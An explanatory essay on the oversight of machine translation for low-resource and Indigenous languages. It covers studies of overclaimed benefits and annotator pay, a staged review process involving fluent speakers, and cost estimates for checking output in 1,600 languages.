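Researchers who work on these languages have begun to question their field's claims about itself. Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, examined 100 papers on multilingual and under-resourced languages. They began with well-known and highly cited papers, then followed citations, looked at prominent research groups and searched an archive for words such as "low-resource", "revival" and "decolonization".

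Two readers went through each paper's introduction, and the abstract when something was missing. They labelled what the paper aimed to achieve, how it would do so and what evidence it offered that the work would help. A paper could receive several labels, and the readers agreed more than 90 per cent of the time.

| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Aimed to serve a particular community | 55% |
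| Aimed to reduce inequality | 48% |
| Relied on weak forms of evidence | 42% |
| Presented technology as the answer to a social problem, without support | 14% |
| Claimed without support to save a language or help decolonise | 11% |

The weak evidence included anecdotes, warnings that a language would disappear, and self-citations. Papers most often supported the promised benefit by citing an earlier paper on language technology (76 papers), while 28 relied on opinion and only nine cited a poll or work from another science. A paper might cite research on endangered languages without explaining how its translation test would lead parents to speak these languages to their children.

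Ousidhoum and colleagues also matched ten of these papers with ten on English or Chinese that addressed the same tasks. Promises of social results, such as disaster relief or easing ethnic tensions, were more common in the papers on smaller languages, even when a paper's main product was a test set. They suggest asking whether anybody would make the same claim about English. To show how odd that can sound, they invented a paper that presents its accuracy on English news as a step towards ending inequality in Europe.

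They use "tokenism" to mean presenting a small act of inclusion, such as hiring annotators from a neglected group, as if it addressed deep inequality. It would be tokenism, for example, if a company paid two speakers to check a hundred sentences and then announced that it was empowering their people. They found signs of tokenism in 17 promotional articles from institutions and projects but give no percentage for the papers, so the charge applies mainly to publicity.

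The study has limits. Two of its three authors read the papers, and they developed some of their categories as they went along. Searching for "decolonization" finds papers that talk about it, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Papers with grand introductions may qualify their claims later, and the team didn't ask the writers. To avoid shaming anyone, the study quotes none of the papers, which makes individual judgements hard to check. Of the 100 papers, 85 did state how their work would lead to a defined result, and the complaint is mostly that they lacked evidence for the link.

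One argument by Ousidhoum and colleagues bears directly on projects like Masakhane. They worry that young researchers join large collaborations out of duty to their language and gain little. They counted papers with more than 15 authors, which rose to 135 in 2025, and found that first-time authors almost never published again. But the count includes every paper with a long author list, whether or not the project was participatory, and there is no matching figure for newcomers on smaller papers. Many of the newcomers had also had only a few months to publish again. Ousidhoum and colleagues also say that these collaborations account for 2 per cent of new authors but only 0.005 per cent of publications. Their own yearly counts put the share of publications at about half a per cent, a hundred times higher. Since each of these papers has several times the usual number of authors, 2 per cent of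 new authors is roughly what one would expect.

The underlying worry is still reasonable. By 2020, more than ten of the over 400 people who had joined Masakhane had published their own work, and Radiya-Dixit cites a survey in which only a third of researchers on smaller languages consistently got credit for the data and models they helped make. Evidence of benefit would have to come from what happens after publication. AI4Bharat has some, because the supreme courts of India and Bangladesh use its tools to translate judicial documents and an Indian education programme uses them to subtitle lectures.

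Ousidhoum and colleagues also point out that belonging to a community doesn't make a researcher its representative, since speakers of the same language differ in income, schooling, age and where they live. This is a serious problem when one native speaker decides what a tool is for, but it matters less when that person reports that a word is wrong. A paper can exaggerate how much a corrected test set will help Hausa speakers and still be right about the errors it corrects.

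## What does adequate oversight require, and can it scale?

Te Hiku's language specialists caught the *haka mua* error because they read the output and could hold back the release. Many projects let speakers read the output but not delay the release, or ask them about the aims but never show them the result. Adequate oversight has to run from the first idea to the system's shutdown. Each of the seven stages below guards against a failure that has already happened.

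| Stage | What fluent speakers do | What the linguist does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the purpose | Say who would use the tool, what for, and whether they want it | Finds out which language people use for which task, and whether they read it | Bird's plan for a million words of Kunwinjku, which almost nobody wanted to record |
| Find out who has authority | Name the people and bodies they recognise | Works out which dialects and places each body covers | Microsoft's agreement in Chile, which Mapuche leaders rejected |
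| Agree terms for data | Decide what to share, and for which uses | Traces where existing texts and recordings came from | Meta's synthetic voices, for which it reports no permission from the Bible readers |
| Check the corpus | Read a random sample and mark what is wrong or unnatural | Identifies dialects, spelling systems and neighbouring languages | Kinyarwanda text under the label "Shona" |
| Test in the intended use | Try real tasks and explain what each output implies | Writes test items for known trouble spots, such as evidentials | Models that took a sarcastic greeting as a sincere welcome |
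| Set conditions for release | Agree which errors must block it | Defines each error so that all readers count it the same way | FEMA's notices, which went out although they looked strange to its own staff |
| Keep a way to report faults and withdraw | Report errors in their own language | Sorts the reports into patterns and tests the repair | Fake Ojibwe word books that returned to sale under new listings |

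### Purpose, authority and terms

Two documents from British Columbia set out much of what adequate oversight requires. The First Peoples’ Cultural Council's *Check Before You Tech!* is a checklist for people who run community language programmes and are considering buying or commissioning software. The council supports more than 200 First Nations communities, which speak 34 languages, according to Global Voices' *FPCC's “Check Before You Tech” guide is now available in Spanish* (2020). The second is a list of ten questions for companies, included in the June 2026 statement by Pine, the council and the Endangered Languages Project.

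In its checklist, the council first asks language teams what their goal is and whether they have considered solutions that don't use technology. For example, an online dictionary may be useful to fluent teachers and advanced learners, but it won't get beginners speaking. The council also asks whether people own suitable phones, whether the tool works without Wi-Fi and whether it can handle the language's writing system. If the answer to any of these is no, even an accurate tool could be useless.

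The checklist assumes that the community is a customer who can ask for a demonstration and decline the product. But Meta did not need customers to release a translator for 1,600 languages, so Pine and the two organisations address companies directly. They ask how a company gets consent before it builds a model, where its data came from, who weighs the benefits against the risks, and what it does when a community objects. The questions set no minimum standard, so a company could answer all ten at length and release the same product. Their value depends on someone publishing the answers and comparing them with what the company did.

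One of the ten questions is how a company verifies that the speakers it works with have "the mandate and authority" to share or verify their community's information. Developers tend to treat checking the language and approving a release as one job. Any fluent reader can report that a text uses the Cree word for "beaver" where it should say "time," but approving a release on a people's behalf requires a mandate, which a reader hired through a translation agency probably doesn't have. A developer should therefore record which dialect each reviewer speaks and whom, if anyone, they represent. Some communities may still be deciding who holds this authority, and the First Peoples' Cultural Council offers a workshop presentation on what language authority is and how to plan for it.

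An agreement about data can be informal and still thorough. Before each recorded tour in Arnhem Land, Bird went through eight points with the guide. He explained what the recording was for and who would hear it, asked the guide not to disclose secret knowledge, and said that the guide could stop at any time and would get the standard rate for cultural work. Afterwards he checked that each person was happy with the result, and one man asked to do his tour again. A senior elder had approved the route to keep anyone from straying into a secret or sacred place.

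Bird also kept the recordings private and let people use them only in that settlement, because he saw no other way to be sure what would happen to them. A company that trains a public model can't promise this, but it can ask for consent again whenever the use changes and once more before release, which is what Pine and the two organisations mean by "continued" consent. The council also warns communities that owning their data means little if a provider stores it in a form they can't use. It advises them to ask whether they will get the data back in an accessible format and whether the provider charges a fee for leaving.

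### Reading the corpus and testing the output

Volunteers have already checked web text in 109 language varieties, with at least 100 lines in 78 of them. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 people, mostly from within the research field, to highlight the text in their own languages on web pages. Two or more people read only 12.9 per cent of the lines. They gave different labels to 3.2 per cent of those lines, and more than half of these disagreements were only about which kind of Arabic it was. So a second reader adds little when the task is simply to identify which language a text is in.

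Existing language identifiers had picked the pages, so the sample wasn't random and the volunteers never saw what those programs had missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues accept this as a necessary compromise, since someone reading random web pages might wait a very long time for one in a small language. A developer checking a finished corpus doesn't have this problem and can draw the lines at random.

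Raters need more guidance to judge a system's output. Alastruey and colleagues added two rules to an existing scale, on which raters score from 1 to 5 how well a translation keeps the meaning. Raters had to mark down translations that used the wrong register (level of formality) and translations that made sense alone but clashed with the rest of the paragraph. Average agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), was 0.80 with the new rules and 0.57 without them. The new rules lowered scores most where the speaker was addressing somebody of higher status. Raters can therefore catch some pragmatic errors in large numbers of sentences if they are told to look for them. But the team also reminded raters who started judging style to judge only meaning, so a stilted sentence could still score well.

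Developers should set the conditions for release before they see the results. Alastruey and colleagues applied a rough rule of this kind to their own ratings. In several directions involving languages with extremely little data, they cancelled the work after more than 80 per cent of the first batch got the lowest score. They left those directions out of the second round, so its average scores don't include the worst cases. A developer could use the same rule to keep those directions out of the product.

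After release, speakers need an address they can write to in their own language and a person who answers. The developer also needs a way to turn off one language without affecting the others, which is possible for a service it runs itself. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only publish a warning and leave the language out of the next version.

### Pay and credit

Oversight depends on people agreeing to do the work, and some have been treated badly on earlier projects. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed researchers and annotators who work on languages with few or moderate resources. The survey recruited through social media, mailing lists and online communities between June and October 2024, and received 81 responses from people working on more than 70 such languages.

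More than two-thirds of respondents said that they had at least once gone without proper credit, such as pay or authorship. Among those who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating data, 40 per cent reported bad experiences. Some said they got company merchandise for months of work. Organisers told others that the benefit to speakers of the language was reward enough, or that joining an online community was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Some researchers reported that more prominent people had taken first authorship on papers despite contributing little.

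The survey also found that some projects recruit people from roughly the right region who may not speak the variety in question, because the usual crowdsourcing websites have few speakers of these languages. More than 60 per cent of respondents worked on these languages partly because existing resources were poor. When asked what was wrong with those resources, 58 per cent mentioned unrepresentative data and 54 per cent mentioned tools that don't match users' needs.

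People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias. "At least once" also doesn't measure how common the problem is. The respondents were researchers and annotators, so the survey can't show how a villager who reads prompts into a phone feels about the arrangement. But 81 people are enough to show that unpaid work on these languages isn't a rare lapse.

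Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend fair pay, for example through legally binding contracts, and agreement about authorship before a project starts. They also want annotators to be able to become co-authors, for instance by choosing and explaining culturally relevant examples. *CommonLID* offered authorship to everyone who annotated at least 100 documents. Authorship is a real reward for a student, but a farmer who checks flood warnings has little use for it and should get money.

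### Ten hours per language

A minimal check asks a fluent speaker to read a random sample of a system's output and look for serious errors, meaning ones that could lead somebody to act wrongly. The size of the sample can come from a rule that statisticians use in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a series of operations without a disaster doesn't mean the risk is zero. If something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n. The reasoning is short:

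1. If a share p of all sentences contains a serious error, the chance that n random sentences are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate that fits a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.
4. So p ≈ 3/n.

A speaker who finds no serious error in 300 sentences can say that the true rate of serious errors is probably under 1 per cent. Checking them takes ten hours at two minutes a sentence. For 1,600 languages it takes 16,000 hours, or eight people working full time for a year. A second reader doubles the hours. If the speaker finds one serious error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 sentences and 100 hours per language.

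Two minutes is a reasonable guess for one judgment, but the time varies widely with the reader and the task. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) timed people judging English-to-Russian translations, most of them by machines. Raters in the field's annual translation contest had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage. Native Russian speakers with strong English took 2.46 minutes using the same method, and professional translators took 6.31 minutes using a more detailed one. Checking whether a sentence is in one's native language is much faster. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identifiers, estimates that a student could check 1,200 sentences in about an hour.

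| Reader and task | Time per item | 300 items | 1,600 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, "Is this your language?" | 3 seconds | 15 minutes | 400 hours |
| Contest rater, marking errors | 34 seconds | 2.8 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Assumption for the minimal check | 2 minutes | 10 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Strong bilingual, marking errors | 2.46 minutes | 12.3 hours | 19,700 hours |
| Professional translator, detailed report | 6.31 minutes | 31.6 hours | 50,500 hours |

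The passages in the Russian study averaged about 35 words, so most were longer than a sentence. For social media posts, which averaged about 18 words, the strong bilinguals took 1.8 minutes, close to the assumed time.

Hurrying the readers to save time would defeat the purpose. The contest raters, who read faster, marked 0.22 major errors per passage, while the strong bilinguals marked 1.68. If the slower readers were right, the faster ones noticed about one major error in eight, and if they found none in 300 passages, the true rate could still be nearly 8 per cent. The comparison is rough, because a passage can contain several errors and the two groups may have defined "major" differently. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference between groups of readers. Two groups using the same method on the same translations marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors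 per passage.

These studies also show why the linguist has to define a serious error narrowly. Popov and colleagues' professional translators found so many faults that neither the machine systems nor the human translation judged alongside them would have passed a test requiring zero major errors. A dropped "not" in a medical instruction should block a release, but clumsy word order shouldn't. The readers don't need elaborate training. Kocmi and colleagues had bilingual speakers and translators highlight the faulty words and give a score out of 100, and this ranked English–German systems about as well as a fuller method that takes longer and needs trained experts.

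The sample also has to resemble real use, because the rule covers only the kind of text that the developer sampled. Translating 300 Bible verses without serious errors is weak evidence that a system can translate a letter from a hospital. Masakhane's volunteers found that a model with a respectable score on religious text could produce almost nothing usable for a health survey. A system meant for clinics, schools and courts therefore needs three samples, which take 30 hours in total. Even a true error rate of 1 per cent is high for a busy service, since one that translates 10,000 sentences a day could make 100 serious errors daily.

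### The difficulty of finding readers

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to checking 1,600 languages, though the usual objection is that nobody can do it. *CHALIS* paid the students who labelled its sentences 500 Czech crowns (about 20 euros) an hour, twice the median wage in Czechia. At that rate, 16,000 hours, or ten for each language, would cost about 320,000 euros. Recruitment and contracts would be extra and could easily cost more than the reading.

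Meta has already commissioned more reading than the minimal check requires. Alastruey and colleagues had three people rate each translation of 1,358 sentences in each of 104 language directions, and of 854 sentences, each translated by two systems, in each of 57 more. That comes to roughly 700,000 ratings. The minimal check, with one person reading each of 300 sentences in 1,600 languages, would need 480,000. The team's ratings covered only 119 language varieties because it wanted to compare systems and test how reliable automatic metrics are.

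Finding the people is harder. Alastruey and colleagues call human evaluation "expensive, slow (or even unfeasible if annotators are not available)", and availability is the most important of these problems. They report that younger people often move to cities and become fluent in an official language and often English, but less so in the language they grew up around. Older people speak that language well, and usually an official language too, but not English. A company that recruits people to compare English with K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, will therefore tend to find younger people who are less fluent in K'iche'. Alastruey and colleagues instead paired such languages with Spanish or another language that older speakers know.

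There are signs that a determined company could get well beyond 119. Meta's speech team set out to record speakers of 350 to 400 languages. All 1,560 languages in Meta's largest translation test have at least part of the Bible, so each presumably had a reader who helped translate it. Some of those people will have died, and others belong to churches whose choice of dialect their neighbours dispute. Regional bodies can shorten the search. The First Peoples' Cultural Council can't decide for the communities it serves, but it knows whom to ask in 34 languages.

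The reading can therefore scale much further than it has so far. Agreeing on the purpose, authority and terms is slower, because it depends on trust, and a company can't set a standard time for earning that. Earning trust took Bird years in a single settlement, and if every language needed that long, a system covering 1,600 of them would never appear. A company could reasonably use a lighter version of these stages where the language has many speakers and the text is public, and keep the slow version for small communities and for recordings of people's voices.

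### Hard cases

If a language has five elderly speakers, having two of them each check the same 300 sentences would take 20 hours they could spend teaching, twelve times the length of all the tours Bird recorded in Arnhem Land. Teachers who learned the language as adults can first remove the obvious nonsense, perhaps with help from a dictionary program or a language model, and leave only the doubtful sentences for the elders. A tool that doesn't generate sentences, such as a phrasebook of 300 recorded ones, may be better, because elders can check every sentence in it and no unknown error rate remains.

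If a language has no agreed spelling, a reader may reject a correct sentence because it uses another town's spelling. The developer can recruit readers who speak each variety and tell them to ignore spelling unless it changes the meaning. Speakers who can't comfortably read their language can listen to the output and explain in another language what they understood. When two readers disagree, a linguist has to work out whether one has found an error or they speak different dialects.

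Rival authorities make it harder to approve a system, but people can still check its output. Readers from both sides can agree that a sentence is nonsense while disagreeing about whether the tool should exist. Publishing who the reviewers were and whom they represented at least stops the developer from presenting one side's approval as everyone's. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend that research papers include similar statements about the annotators' backgrounds and the researchers' knowledge of the language.

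Some speakers have more important work to do than checking language technology. Higher pay helps those who need the income, but it can also draw a fluent teacher away from a nursery that has no replacement. If the people who could check a system decide that teaching matters more, the developer should accept their decision and can ask again in a few years. Pine and the two organisations advise communities not to rush into AI partnerships, and waiting rarely does communities much harm unless the tool is for emergencies.

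### If nobody can check

Bird's proposal to concentrate translation and speech recognition on contact languages would make readers much easier to find, because these languages have far more speakers who read. He describes an African scholar who hoped a translation app would help a friend in Switzerland learn about traditional food from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yorùbá dialects the app would use, and how it would handle ingredients that have no English name. The friend already mixed some Yorùbá into her English and wanted to learn more, so Bird sketched a tool that would help her speak Yorùbá herself. The grandmother would hear every sentence and could correct it immediately, which is more oversight than any sample provides.

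Tools for contact languages need their own checks, because a speech recogniser for Aboriginal English could still mistake a thoughtful silence for the end of an answer. The proposal also does not help a patient who speaks only a small language. Activists such as Aguilar Gil, who want courts and health services to work in Indigenous languages, could fairly object that it accepts the present division between languages used in public life and those used at home.

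Another option is to cover fewer languages. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that, when translating into English, their model conveys the core meaning of most sentences for about 440 of the 1,560 languages they tested, and reaches a good standard for about 130. These estimates come from Bible text and an automatic metric. For translation out of English, they can't say how many languages have "good enough" output without extensive human evaluation. A company could release only the languages and directions that readers have passed and add others as it finds readers. Checking 440 languages would take 4,400 hours. Speakers of the remaining languages would lose a rough tool that some of them might have improved. Releasing the model to researchers and community groups, while keeping those languages out of consumer products, would reduce this loss but wouldn't satisfy communities that object to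 open release.

A company that won't narrow its coverage can at least label the output that nobody has checked. A useful label would state who read the output, in which dialect, on what subject, how many sentences they read and what they found. "Supports 1,600 languages" gives none of this information. The label should appear next to the translation, in the small language as well as in English, because few users read technical papers. Labeling is cheap and honest, but FEMA's experience suggests that doubt alone doesn't stop people from using bad text. The label also disappears when somebody copies the text. An unchecked translation in an encyclopedia article or an asylum application then looks the same as a checked one, and the person relying on it may never learn that nobody checked it.
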